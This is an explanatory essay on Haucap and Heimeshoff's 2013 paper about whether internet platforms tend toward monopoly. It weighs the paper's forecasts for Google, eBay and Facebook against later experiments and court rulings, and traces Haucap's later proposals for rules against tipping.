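# Haucap and Heimeshoff on whether the internet drives competition or monopoly

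## The paper's question and its five forces of concentration

A platform is a service that brings together groups who want to reach each other, such as buyers and sellers on eBay or searchers and advertisers on Google. By the early 2010s, many of these markets had a single leading firm. The European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission were looking into the business practices of Google, eBay and other internet firms, and economists disagreed about whether ordinary competition law was adequate. Haucap and Heimeshoff (2013) used the economics of platforms to study the problem in *Google, Facebook, Amazon, eBay*.

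Justus Haucap and Ulrich Heimeshoff both worked at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics, which Haucap directed. They circulated the text as an institute discussion paper in early 2013. The journal *International Economics and Economic Policy* published it online that August and in print in 2014. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Haucap served from 2006 to 2014 on the Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, and chaired it from 2008 to 2012. Heimeshoff had written his doctorate on telecommunications economics under Haucap's supervision.

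Haucap and Heimeshoff consider it fairly obvious that Google, YouTube, Facebook and Skype come close to monopolies. They ask why, and how long this will last. You can't tell from a 90% market share alone whether barriers keep rivals out or the firm has a better product that nobody has beaten yet. In the second case, the market may show what economists call Schumpeterian competition, after Joseph Schumpeter, in which innovation replaces one temporary monopolist with another. A huge market share in any one year would then be little cause for alarm.

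This is a sensible test but a hard one to apply. Both explanations can be true of the same firm, which may win with a better product and then enjoy barriers that the victory created. Nor does the paper fix how many years count as "temporary". The nearest thing to a yardstick comes in the conclusion, where Haucap and Heimeshoff treat eBay, with more than a decade in the lead, as the notable exception to Schumpeterian turnover. (They think Google's and Facebook's positions need not last, and see no case so far for rules beyond general competition law.)

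The paper is a thirteen-page conceptual survey with no new model or dataset. Haucap and Heimeshoff summarise existing theory and apply it to search engines, online auctions and social networks, using market-share figures from other sources. They barely analyse Amazon, although it is in the title. They mention it as a firm that lowers search costs and as a place to search for products without Google, and add in one sentence at the end of the eBay discussion that many of the same insights apply to it.

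### Network effects, direct and indirect

A direct network effect makes a service more useful to each user as more people of the same kind use it. Skype is the paper's main example, since each new user is one more person to call. An indirect network effect occurs when more users on one side of a platform attract more users on the other side. On eBay, more buyers attract sellers because goods are more likely to sell and competition among bidders pushes up auction prices. More sellers give buyers a wider choice, which attracts more of them.

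Buyers in an auction are rivals, so the direct effect of more users on one's own side can be negative, as Haucap (2019) points out in *Competition and Competition Policy in a Data-Driven Economy*. Buyers benefit each other only indirectly, through the sellers. Economists usually call a market two-sided when such indirect effects are very important.

A new platform in such a market has a chicken-and-egg problem. Sellers stay away until there are buyers, and buyers stay away until there are sellers. Platforms often let one side in cheaply, or for nothing, and earn their money on the other; consumers pay nothing for Acrobat Reader, for instance. The discount goes to the side that reacts more strongly to price. (One sentence of the 2013 paper has this backwards and makes the more price-sensitive side pay the subsidy. The next sentence, on where the profits arise, has it right, and Haucap's 2019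 article corrects the slip.)

The American economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee, in *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms*, show why prices behave so oddly here. Suppose a platform raises its price for group A. Some members of A leave. Group B now finds the platform less attractive, so some of B leave too, which drives away more of A, and so on. Let $e_A$ be the percentage of group A that a 1% price rise would drive away if B stayed put. Let $\theta_A$ be the percentage change in A's participation when B's changes by 1%, and $\theta_B$ the same thing the other way round. If the successive rounds die out, the full response is

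$$E_A = \frac{e_A}{1-\theta_A\theta_B}$$

If $e_A = 1$ and both $\theta$s are 0.7 (invented values), the platform loses about 2% of group A after the 1% price rise, twice what A's own price sensitivity would suggest. Because of this effect, a platform may make the most profit by charging one side less than cost, or even paying it, without trying to drive a rival out of business. A free product is therefore weak evidence of predatory pricing for a competition authority.

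### What pushes concentration up and what holds it down

Many platform markets have several competing firms, though network effects alone would leave each market with one. Haucap and Heimeshoff cite online estate agents, travel agencies and many dating sites. Haucap repeated the passage in 2019, writing that these platforms "(still) co-exist". To explain why some markets become more concentrated than others, the paper borrows five forces from a 2008 handbook chapter by Evans and Schmalensee; *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* is a draft of that chapter. Indirect network effects and economies of scale raise concentration. Capacity limits, differentiation between platforms and multi-homing (using several competing platforms at the same time) lower it.

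Haucap and Wenzel (2011) had already set out the same five factors in *Wettbewerb im Internet* ("Competition on the Internet"). They reached much the same conclusion, that there is no general tendency towards concentration online and no general need for special regulation.

**Indirect network effects** make a platform with more customers on both sides worth more to both, according to Evans and Schmalensee, so the leader tends to widen its lead unless a rival offers something that makes up for being smaller. They add, as the 2013 paper does not, that the effect may weaken as a platform grows, because each extra participant adds less to the chance of finding a match. Someone who can choose among 5,000 second-hand bicycles gains little from 5,000 more, so at that point a smaller marketplace has little disadvantage.

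**Economies of scale** arise because costs are largely fixed. For eBay, Expedia or Booking.com, most of the cost is in running the databases, and one more transaction costs almost nothing while the database has spare capacity. A larger firm therefore spreads the same fixed cost over more transactions. This advantage can run out. Evans and Schmalensee mention the long delays to Microsoft's Vista operating system as a sign that big software platforms become slow and expensive to extend.

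**Capacity limits** are easiest to see in a nightclub or at a trade fair, where the room fills up. They are less obvious online, but Haucap and Heimeshoff identify two. One is advertising space, since users tolerate only so many advertisements, and the other concerns the mix of users. A dating site that admits only academics saves its members from sorting through everybody else; thousands of users from outside the group would make the search longer and might add no value. Evans and Schmalensee call this force congestion, which fits the dating example better. By 2019 Haucap thought that capacity constraints played virtually no role in online markets, although his article from that year keeps both examples. If Haucap's later judgement is right, platform markets stay competitive mainly through differentiation and multi-homing.

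**Differentiation** depends on how much users' tastes vary, and the more they vary, the more platforms the market can support. Platforms can differ in quality, as when one attracts the high-income readers advertisers want, or in subject, as when one site serves sailors and another golfers. The academics' dating site is also an example of differentiation, so the boundary between capacity limits and differentiation is not very sharp.

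**Multi-homing** lets a small platform coexist with a large one, because users can try the newcomer without giving up the incumbent. Travel agencies are the paper's best example. A traveller can compare flights on several sites, and an airline or hotel can appear on all of them. Pricing also matters, because users must pay a flat fee again on every additional platform but pay a per-use charge only when they use the platform.

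Concentration also depends on switching costs, which are the money, time, data or reputation that a user loses by moving to a rival. They are low for a traveller but high for an eBay seller, who would leave behind a record of honest sales, and for a member of a social network, who would have to persuade friends to move as well.

Evans and Schmalensee surveyed a handful of platform industries in the United States, using figures from 2001 to 2004, and found monopolies and near-monopolies relatively uncommon. Visa had 45% of card purchases, Sony had 63% of game-console shipments in North America, and the fifty largest estate agencies together had 23% of their market. But Microsoft took 96% of the revenue from operating systems for personal computers. Although many software developers wrote programs for several systems, most of their customers used only one, so multi-homing on one side does not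 guarantee competition. The sample consists largely of industries such as newspapers, television and estate agencies, in which distance or regulation had long kept firms apart, so it is a weak basis for expectations about the internet.

The list gives the direction of each force's effect on concentration but not its size. An analyst can use it to decide what to examine, but not to predict whether strong network effects will outweigh easy multi-homing when a market has both.

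### Why one platform can be efficient

Haucap and Heimeshoff add that a monopoly platform may be good for its users, which would be surprising in an ordinary market. They rely on the theorists Bernard Caillaud and Bruno Jullien, who showed in 2003 that network effects are greatest when everybody uses the same platform. Strong network effects therefore tend both to concentrate a market and to make that concentration efficient.

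In an example with invented numbers that is not from the paper, there are 100 buyers and 100 sellers, and each buyer gains 1 euro for every ten sellers they can reach.

| Arrangement | Gain per buyer | Gain of all buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Two platforms, one with 60 buyers and 60 sellers, the other with 40 and 40 | €6 on the larger, €4 on the smaller | €520 |
| One platform with everybody on it | €10 | €1,000 |
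| Two platforms, every seller on both | €10 | €1,000 |

In the split market, 60 buyers gain 6 euros each and 40 buyers gain 4 euros each, for a total of 520 euros. If a share $s$ of each group uses one platform and the rest use the other, the total is $1000\,(s^2+(1-s)^2)$. This total is lowest, at 500 euros, when the split is even, so evenly matched competitors, the ideal in most markets, are the worst outcome here for buyers as a group.

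The split is also unstable. A buyer on the smaller platform gets 4 euros and could get 6 by moving. Suppose ten buyers move and ten sellers follow to reach them. The platforms then have shares of 70 and 30, and the gap in value has grown from 2 euros to 4, so the remaining users have a stronger reason to leave. Unless something stops this process, everybody ends up on one platform. Economists call this shift to one dominant platform tipping. The 2013 paper describes the mechanism and raises the question of whether such markets are "quasi naturally converging towards a monopoly structure", but it doesn't use the word "tipping". Haucap uses the phrase "tippy markets" in his 2019 article.

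The pull disappears if we assume instead that buyers gain nothing from any seller beyond the fortieth. A buyer then gets 4 euros on either platform of the split market, the total is 400 euros with one platform or with two, and nobody has a reason to move. This is the most extreme case of Evans and Schmalensee's point about fading network effects.

The bottom row of the table weakens the case for monopoly more. When every seller lists on both platforms, each buyer can reach all 100 sellers from either one. Buyers get their full 1,000 euros and have no reason to gather on one platform, and the two firms still have to compete for them. In 2013 Haucap and Heimeshoff counted multi-homing among the forces that favour competition but did not connect it with the efficiency argument. Haucap made that connection in 2019, saying that network effects make concentration efficient only "as long as multi-homing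 is not possible".

Haucap attached two conditions. Multi-homing has to be easy enough on both sides (in the example, the sellers' side alone is enough). The benefit also has to come from being able to deal with many partners, rather than from actually dealing with as many as possible. Search engines may fail the second condition, because they use data from people's searches to improve, and two engines that split the searches each get less data.

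The paper's historical parallels also suggest that trade can gather in one place without one company owning it. Haucap and Heimeshoff mention exchanges, and car and antique dealers who settle in the same neighbourhood, to show that a single marketplace saves search costs. But a street of antique shops has many owners. Estate agencies in the United States likewise share a market for homes through a listing service that, as Evans and Schmalensee note, shows a property to the customers of all member agencies.

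The 1,000 euros is also only the gain at a single moment, before subtracting any platform fees. A sole platform could charge each buyer almost 10 euros for entry and keep nearly the whole gain. If there are two platforms and every seller is on both, a buyer facing a high fee on one can switch to the other without losing access to any seller. Sellers are less well protected, because each platform is still the only way to reach the buyers who use no other.

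Innovation is missing as well. A newcomer with better technology might offer each buyer a gain of 1.50 euros per ten sellers. If everyone moved, buyers together would gain 1,500 euros instead of 1,000. But the first buyer to move alone would find no sellers there and lose 10 euros. The coordination that made the monopoly efficient now protects it even though a better service is available. This is the lasting barrier that Haucap and Heimeshoff set out to find.

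The sum also doesn't reflect abuse. Suppose every seller in a market lists on two platforms, and the larger platform makes its sellers sign a contract not to list anywhere else. The smaller platform loses its sellers, then its buyers, and closes. Buyers have 1,000 euros both before and after the contract.

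## What the paper predicted for Google, eBay and Facebook, and what happened

Haucap and Heimeshoff thought eBay had the safest position of the three firms they studied closely. They judged each firm largely by what a user would lose by leaving it. An eBay seller would lose a reputation, while a Google user could try Bing and lose almost nothing. Facebook's members could lose touch with friends if they left, but they could join a second network without leaving. Haucap and Heimeshoff therefore thought that Google and Facebook might well be overtaken, and that eBay probably would not be. They didn't say whether Google or Facebook was likely to be overtaken sooner.

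### Google and search

According to the paper, Google had 97% of searches in Germany and 71% in the United States at the end of 2010. It trailed Baidu in China, where Baidu had 73%, Yandex in Russia, where Yandex had 62%, and Yahoo in Japan, where Yahoo had 51%.

History gave Haucap and Heimeshoff a reason to think that such leads could end. AltaVista was the leading search engine in the West when Google entered in 1998, and Google overtook it with better results. Yandex did the same to Rambler in Russia. Network effects also looked weaker than on eBay. A searcher gains nothing directly from other searchers, and advertisers pay per click, so ten small sites that deliver 1,000 clicks each may be worth as much to them as one that delivers 10,000. (A large search engine still saves them the trouble of running ten campaigns, and it can aim advertisements better.)

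Their main doubt concerned the record of past searches and clicks, which search engines use to improve their results. The economists Cédric Argenton and Jens Prüfer argued in 2012 that this record was the real barrier, because a rich competitor can buy the same computers as Google but not Google's past searches. Geoffrey Manne and Joshua Wright had argued in 2011 that extra data is worth less and less, and that Google, Yahoo and Bing already had so much that more wasn't worth the cost of processing it. Haucap and Heimeshoff reported the dispute without settling it. Haucap took a firmer position a year later in *Marktdominanz von Google, Amazon und Co* (Haucap and Kehder, 2014), which traced Google's market power more to the quality of its services and the data it could collect and combine than to switching costs or network effects.

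Google has kept its lead in search. Its worldwide share was still about 90% in 2024, and a US court put its American share at 89% for 2020. The 89% and the 71% for 2010 come from different counts, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of another search engine replacing Google as Google replaced AltaVista.

The best evidence on why comes from a field experiment. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, recruited American desktop users in the spring of 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, nearly all of whom used Google at the start. The researchers assigned the Google users at random to several groups, including these:

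| What the researchers did | What the Google users did |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those who switched were still on Bing after two months |

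In the second group, about 19% of everyone who received the offer ended up choosing Bing, compared with 1.2% in the first group, who chose without a trial. Two-thirds of those who stayed with Bing and answered an exit survey said it was better than they had expected. In the third group, 38% of the people who kept Bing said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

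Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these choices and found that switching costs in the narrow sense were negligible, as Haucap and Heimeshoff had said. But about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they use, and many others underrate the one they haven't tried. In a simulation without inattention, switching costs or mistaken beliefs, Bing's share of the two-firm market rises from 11% to 24%.

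This is fairly direct evidence that Google has both a better product and a barrier around it. The product counts for more, since Google would keep about three-quarters of the market if every user were attentive and well informed. But the barrier is large enough to halve the market share of Bing, its main rival. Defaults matter because people who start on Google rarely find out what Bing is like. The 2013 paper's discussion of search doesn't mention defaults.

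The experiment left out phones, where changing the search engine may be harder, and its participants were online survey takers with more education than the average American. Three of the researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, had been a litigation consultant for Google.

Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, estimated that when regulators changed search defaults, Google lost less than one percentage point of market share in the European Economic Area but more than ten points in Russia and Turkey. They attribute the gap to differences between the markets and to details of the measures, such as how many users each one reached. The Russian result would also fit the American experiment, because Russians already knew Yandex and so had less to learn about it.

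#### How much the search data are worth

Allcott and colleagues used their extension to secretly reverse the order of Bing's results for some participants, who noticed that the results were worse but mostly kept using Bing. Bing's share among these users fell by 3.4 percentage points, though the margin of error includes both no effect and a fall of nine points. From Bing's logs, the researchers also estimated that if Bing had Google's data, the share of searches in which users click on a result would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest.

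A German experiment gives data a larger role. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. Cliqz ran the same queries through the same algorithm several times and varied only the amount of past user data that the algorithm could draw on. Outside assessors rated results without knowing which search engine had produced them. For popular queries, more data made almost no difference, and Cliqz was about as good as Google. For rare queries, more data improved the results substantially. Cliqz fell far behind Google on these, and they made up 74% of the traffic. (One of the researchers is the same Jens Prüfer who had argued in 2012 that data was the barrier.)

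The two findings can be reconciled. In Bing's logs, quality rises with the logarithm of the number of past searches, so every doubling of the data adds about the same amount. Bing is a few doublings behind Google, while a search engine a thousandth of Bing's size is about ten doublings behind Bing. Manne and Wright therefore seem to have been roughly right about the large firms, and Argenton and Prüfer about a newcomer. Argenton and Prüfer's result matters more for Haucap and Heimeshoff's forecast, which was about whether a newcomer could displace Google as Google had displaced AltaVista.

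User data can also deter newcomers from entering a market. Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller in which this data makes each improvement cheaper to develop. If a small firm invests heavily and launches a better product, the leader can copy it at lower cost and win back its customers. Investors who foresee this won't fund the small firm, and the leader then faces less pressure to innovate. In such a market, a long period without challengers is weak evidence that the leader is good.

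#### The American judgment

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in Washington that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside the results. He found that Google was the best search engine and had earned much of its success. But about half of all American searches went through defaults that Google paid for, and it spent about $26 billion on them in 2021. The payments also kept data away from competitors, and Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in 17.5 years.

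That last comparison measures how much data Google has, but judging by the Bing logs, the extra data would do little for a rival of Bing's size. Other evidence from the trial is harder for Google to explain. Its internal experiments indicated that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. Haucap and Heimeshoff had written that low switching costs forced Google to defend its position against constant innovation and entry, and a firm in that situation could hardly let its quality slip without losing business.

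Google has appealed the ruling. Mulholland, its vice president for regulatory affairs, wrote that the ruling "ignored the reality that people use Google because they want to" (*Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). In its brief of 22 May, Google argues that Mehta applied the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice defended the liability finding in October in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Many outsiders have also filed briefs, including Manne, Allcott and Gentzkow. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December, as Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports, so the appeal on liability was still undecided at the start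 of that month.

### eBay and online auctions

eBay's share of online auctions in the United States was 80% in 1998 and almost 99% in 2008. Haucap and Heimeshoff thought it "not likely to erode within any foreseeable time horizon", and they gave more reasons for this than for any other forecast in the paper.

Most of the reasons concern sellers. Several studies had found that sellers with good ratings get higher prices, an advantage they would lose by starting again on another site. Many small sellers also offer a single unusual item. An auction for such an item needs many bidders, and on a small site it may end far below what the item is worth. Buyers would lose less by leaving, but they have no reason to look elsewhere while the sellers stay.

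eBay also had help from a competitor. Under a contract from 2002, eBay left the Japanese auction market to Yahoo, and Yahoo closed its auction sites in Germany, the UK, France, Italy, Spain and Ireland. Haucap and Heimeshoff considered this almost certainly illegal. It also complicates their argument, because eBay's long lead in Europe is weaker evidence for the power of reputation if its strongest rival had agreed to go away.

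No other general auction site has displaced eBay in the United States or Europe, so the forecast was right about auction sites. But auctions became a small part of online trade, and even of eBay's own sales. By 2010, three years before the paper came out, fixed-price sales already made up more than half of the value sold on eBay. The company sold goods worth about $75 billion in 2024, roughly as much as a decade earlier, although it had sold its large Korean business in between. American online retail sales nearly quadrupled over the same period. Amazon now has over a third of that market and eBay a few percent.

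A year later, Haucap himself used the distinction between a narrow and a wide market in writing about Amazon with Kehder. They pointed out that Amazon had about 80% of online book sales in Germany but only about 25% of all book sales, and was therefore far from a monopolist. The 2013 paper warns that concentration in online trading depends on how one defines the market, but it gives only eBay's share of auctions.

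Second-hand goods are a fairer test, since they were eBay's original business and the paper's conclusion refers to "private online auctions". eBay has lost ground here too, to services without bidding. Vinted, a Lithuanian company that began with used clothes, charges buyers instead of sellers. Facebook opened its Marketplace in 2016, and many people in Germany sell locally through the classifieds site Kleinanzeigen, which belonged to eBay until 2021. eBay stopped charging private sellers in Germany in 2023 and in the UK in 2024. It would have had little reason to give up that income if those sellers had nowhere else to go.

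The barriers that Haucap and Heimeshoff described were real, but they protected one way of selling. Unlike an auction, a fixed-price sale needs only one buyer. Vinted also holds the buyer's money until the item arrives, so the buyer relies less on the seller's record. And someone selling clothes for the first time has no reputation to lose by choosing another site.

### Facebook and social networks

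For social networks, Haucap and Heimeshoff relied on multi-homing, the use of several networks at once. Setting up a second profile takes little time, and people had reason to do so, for instance to keep Facebook for friends and LinkedIn or Xing for work. Haucap and Heimeshoff also argued that Facebook could lose its users as the VZ networks in Germany (studiVZ, schülerVZ and meinVZ) had. Those networks had been popular with students and schoolchildren but lost many of their active members to Facebook within a short time.

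The argument is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the paper, where switching costs between social networks are "generally much higher" than between search engines because friends have to move together. Network effects could also explain the German example, since they favour the larger network and Facebook was drawing members from all over the world. On this reading, the VZ networks fell because the market tipped towards Facebook, which gives no reason to expect a newer network to displace it.

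#### Problems with the paper's figures

The paper's table for Germany gives Facebook 130 million "unique visitors" in 2011 and a market share of 67%. Germany had about 80 million inhabitants, so the figure is probably a number of visits, or includes the same people several times.

The share would be misleading even with a correct count. If all 100 people in a town use Facebook and 50 of them also use Xing, Facebook's "market share" is 67% (100 of 150 visitors), although it reaches everybody in town. Multi-homing makes the market look less concentrated in such a table even when nobody has left the leading network.

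The worldwide table, for August 2011 to August 2012, is odder. Facebook comes first with 64%, followed by StumbleUpon, a service that suggested web pages to its users, with 16%. LinkedIn, which had well over 100 million members, has 0.3%. The most likely explanation is that the table counts clicks from each site to the rest of the web, since StumbleUpon was designed to send its users to other sites. Haucap and Heimeshoff used the two tables to argue that social networks were less concentrated than search or auctions, but neither table can support that comparison.

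#### Entry after 2013

Haucap and Heimeshoff called the arrival of Google+ in 2011 an interesting development and left its future open. Google+ was a strong test of their argument because it had a rich owner, free membership and a huge number of existing Google users to draw on. It failed nonetheless. Google announced in 2018 that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds, and it closed the consumer version the next year. People could easily have a profile on both Facebook and Google+, but a second profile is of little use if their friends aren't active there.

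Instagram and WhatsApp did better, because each did something better than Facebook and people could use them alongside it. Facebook bought both, agreeing to pay $1 billion for Instagram in April 2012 and $19 billion for WhatsApp in February 2014. The paper mentions neither company, although it appeared more than a year after the Instagram deal. Easy multi-homing had let the newcomers enter the market, as Haucap and Heimeshoff said it would, but it couldn't keep them independent. Nobody can know whether Instagram would have grown into a full rival on its own.

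TikTok grew into a rival to Facebook. Its owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, launched it outside China in 2017, and by 2021 it had a billion users a month. It shows people videos chosen by an algorithm, mostly from strangers, so a new user needs no friends there. Facebook's direct network effects gave it little protection against such a service.

Competition from TikTok was also decisive in the main American case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020, alleging that the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp had preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking". Judge James Boasberg ruled against the commission on 18 November 2025. The commission had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the judgment, and Boasberg found that Meta competed with TikTok and YouTube. By then, posts from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans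 spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram.

The ruling is consistent with Haucap and Heimeshoff's view that Facebook's position was open to challenge. It is weaker evidence on whether the purchases did harm before TikTok arrived. The commission has appealed, and Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and others have urged the appeals court not to revive the case.

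### Which positions lasted

Google has kept its market most completely of the three, though according to the paper its users faced the lowest switching costs. eBay kept its auction business but lost its importance in online trade. Facebook still has the largest network of friends, with over three billion users a month, but it now competes for their time with a company that wasn't a rival in 2013.

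How difficult it was to leave a platform predicted this order poorly. That difficulty matters to people who are thinking of leaving, and most Google users never considered it. On eBay it discouraged established sellers from leaving, but new sellers could start on Vinted or Amazon. People could use TikTok without leaving Facebook.

The paper's examples of displaced market leaders also came from young markets. When Google passed AltaVista and Facebook passed the VZ networks, most people who would eventually use a search engine or a social network had not yet chosen one. A challenger in 2013 had to change the established habits of hundreds of millions of people.

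Haucap soon changed part of the ranking. In 2014 he and Kehder wrote that switching costs and network effects protected Facebook better than Google, and that Facebook might become the greater danger to competition. Instead, Facebook faced a rival of comparable size within a few years, while Google has so far faced none among search engines, although AI assistants now answer some of the same questions.

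## From "no special rules" to rules against tipping

Haucap and Heimeshoff ended their paper by saying that going further than general competition law "appears not to be warranted so far". General competition law applies to every industry and consists of merger control and the bans on cartels and on abuse of a dominant position. Google could still face an abuse case under these rules, and eBay's deal with Yahoo to stay out of each other's markets almost certainly broke them.

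Their reasons followed from the theory. Where network effects are strong, nobody can tell in advance whether a dominant platform helps or harms efficiency. Regulation might also discourage innovation, because fewer firms would try to become the next leader if the state limited what a leader can earn. And in many online markets, one leader had already replaced another.

The last reason didn't cover eBay, which the paper treats as the exception. Two German authors, von Blanckenburg and Michaelis, had called for stronger regulation of eBay in two 2008 articles. Haucap and Heimeshoff answered in half a sentence that there were "good and valid counter-arguments, based on innovation incentives". This reply is weak, since a firm that can't lose its position also has little reason to innovate. But eBay lost ground to Amazon, Vinted and others without any special regulation, so the paper's advice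 not to regulate eBay more strongly turned out better than its forecast about eBay's position.

### Three remedies for biased search results

In 2013 Google's competitors were complaining that it favoured its own services, such as maps and travel, in its search results. The Federal Trade Commission had decided not to bring a case, while the European Commission was still investigating. Haucap and Heimeshoff thought it speculative to judge the complaints without more facts, but they discussed three things an authority could do if it found Google guilty.

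The most drastic proposal was to make Google publish its search algorithm. Haucap and Heimeshoff rejected this as disproportionate, because the algorithm is central to Google's business and the main thing on which search engines compete. Lawmakers have since preferred to let officials inspect algorithms in confidence. The EU's 2022 Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms, gives the European Commission access to their data and algorithms. Haucap and Schweitzer (2021), in *Die Fesselung der Tech-Giganten* ("Shackling the Tech Giants"), welcomed this power when the act was still a draft. Cabral, Haucap and colleagues (2021), in *The EU Digital Markets Act*, a report by six economists for the Commission, suggested placing rotating teams of auditors inside the platforms to run experiments on the algorithms.

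#### Sharing search data

Argenton and Prüfer had proposed making Google share its data on past searches. Haucap and Heimeshoff took no side, because economists disagreed about what the extra data was worth. By 2019 Haucap wanted easier access to data in general, except for personal data, which privacy law usually protects. Competition law seldom forces a firm to share something like a telephone line, since the firm took the risk of building it and can't use it once a competitor has taken it over. But two firms can use the same data at once, and firms sometimes collect it as a by-product of another service.

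Both the EU and an American court have since adopted some form of data sharing. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to offer other search engines its data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair terms, after making personal data anonymous. The anonymity requirement is a problem because small search engines mainly lack data on rare queries, which are also the most likely to identify the people who typed them. DuckDuckGo, a small competitor, complained in 2024 that Google's data set left out about 99% of queries. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and on what terms.

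In the United States, Judge Mehta ordered a narrower version on 2 September 2025, as a remedy for the monopoly he had found the year before. Google must give qualified competitors parts of its search index and some data on how people use its results, but no advertising data. Mehta also banned exclusive distribution contracts. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he allowed it to keep paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine.

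If Google wins its appeal against the monopoly finding, the data-sharing duty will fall as well. Google argues that "[c]ompetition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers have also appealed, seeking to stop Google's payments for default placement (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban, Google stays "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The parties also disagree about what the existing order means, and Google has told the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

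Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, considers the remedies far too mild for the offence. He works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government. He points out that in September 2026 a second judge, Leonie Brinkema, also declined to break up Google, in a separate case about its advertising tools. None of the three remedies that Haucap and Heimeshoff discussed would have affected the default payments, which are now a main point of the American appeal.

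#### Marking Google's own links

The mildest remedy, which Haucap suggested in 2012, was for Google to put a coloured background behind links to its own services, as it did with advertisements. Users who noticed the colour and disliked the results could go to another search engine, so transparency "should resolve most of the problems". This depends on users comparing search engines, but in the American experiment about a third never paid attention to which one they used.

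Google offered the European Commission something similar in 2013, proposing to label its own services and link to competing ones. The Commission dropped the deal the following year after competitors objected. In 2017 it fined Google 2.42 billion euros for favouring its shopping service and required it to treat competitors equally. The Digital Markets Act now forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than those of other companies.

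Cabral and colleagues had recommended such a ban, with exceptions only in extreme cases. This was a big change for Haucap from coloured backgrounds, but six people wrote the panel's report, and he is more hesitant in his paper with Schweitzer from the same year. He and Schweitzer wrote that if Amazon lists its own product first, it is far from obvious whether this is favouritism or a justified ranking, especially when a self-learning algorithm produces the list.

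### Who cites the paper

By May 2026 the database IDEAS listed 66 works that cite Haucap and Heimeshoff, counting different versions of the same work once. Haucap wrote or co-wrote eight of them and Oliver Budzinski, an economist at Ilmenau, twelve, which together make up nearly a third of the total. IDEAS covers mainly economics, so it misses many citations in law and media studies.

Researchers outside competition economics have still cited the paper. The media scholars Poell, Nieborg and van Dijck did so in *Platformisation* (2019), as did Durand and Milberg (2020) in an article on intellectual monopoly in global supply chains. Budzinski and Köhler (2015) wrote about Amazon, which Haucap and Heimeshoff had barely discussed. Some citations can only be incidental, such as one in a study of sustainability indicators for the circular economy.

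Haucap cited the paper in two 2019 policy articles, once on the growing importance of platforms and once on the tendency of platform markets to become concentrated. He didn't cite its policy advice in either article, and both argue for new rules.

### The proposal to protect multi-homing

Haucap came to this view gradually. In 2017 Germany told its competition authority and courts what to consider when judging a platform's market power: network effects, multi-homing and switching costs, economies of scale, access to data, and pressure from innovation. The list resembles the five forces but omits capacity limits and differentiation. It is based on a recommendation by the Monopolies Commission, which Haucap had by then left. In *Ordnungspolitik in der digitalen Welt* ("Economic Policy in the Digital World"), Haucap and Heimeshoff called the 2017 changes to competition law sensible.

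In *Chancen der Digitalisierung nutzen* ("Using the Opportunities of Digitalisation", June 2017), Haucap, Cassel and Thomas still expected digitalisation to intensify competition, at least in the short run. They warned that platform markets could become highly concentrated in the longer run, and advised the government to review the law and adapt it where necessary.

The German economics ministry commissioned such a review in January 2018 from Haucap, the economist Wolfgang Kerber and the lawyers Heike Schweitzer and Robert Welker. It wanted to know whether competition authorities had to wait too long before they could act. The four published their study that September, and Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019) summarised it in English in *Modernizing the Law on Abuse of Market Power in the Digital Age*.

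They advised against making intervention easier in all cases, because this would create legal uncertainty and the gaps they had found were few and specific. They also advised against an American-style ban on monopolisation, which in their view had worked no better.

The main gap was in markets that had not yet tipped. The 2017 list helps an authority show that a platform is dominant, but the ban on abuse applies only once it is, which may be too late. Haucap and colleagues pointed out that tipping doesn't always happen naturally, since a platform can cause it by making it hard for users to multi-home or switch. They proposed banning such obstruction where it is likely to promote tipping, even if the platform is not yet dominant. The ban would cover platforms in markets with only a few large firms, and platforms with "superior market power", which in German law means a firm much larger than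 its next competitor. A platform could defend itself by showing that multi-homing would make the service less efficient.

Haucap explained in his 2019 article why a platform need not control the whole market to shut out others. Suppose a market has 100 sellers and a newcomer needs 70 of them to cover its fixed costs (invented figures). If the leader signs exclusive contracts with 31, the newcomer can't survive, even if the other 69 join it. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston proved a general result of this kind in 2000, and network effects make the problem worse.

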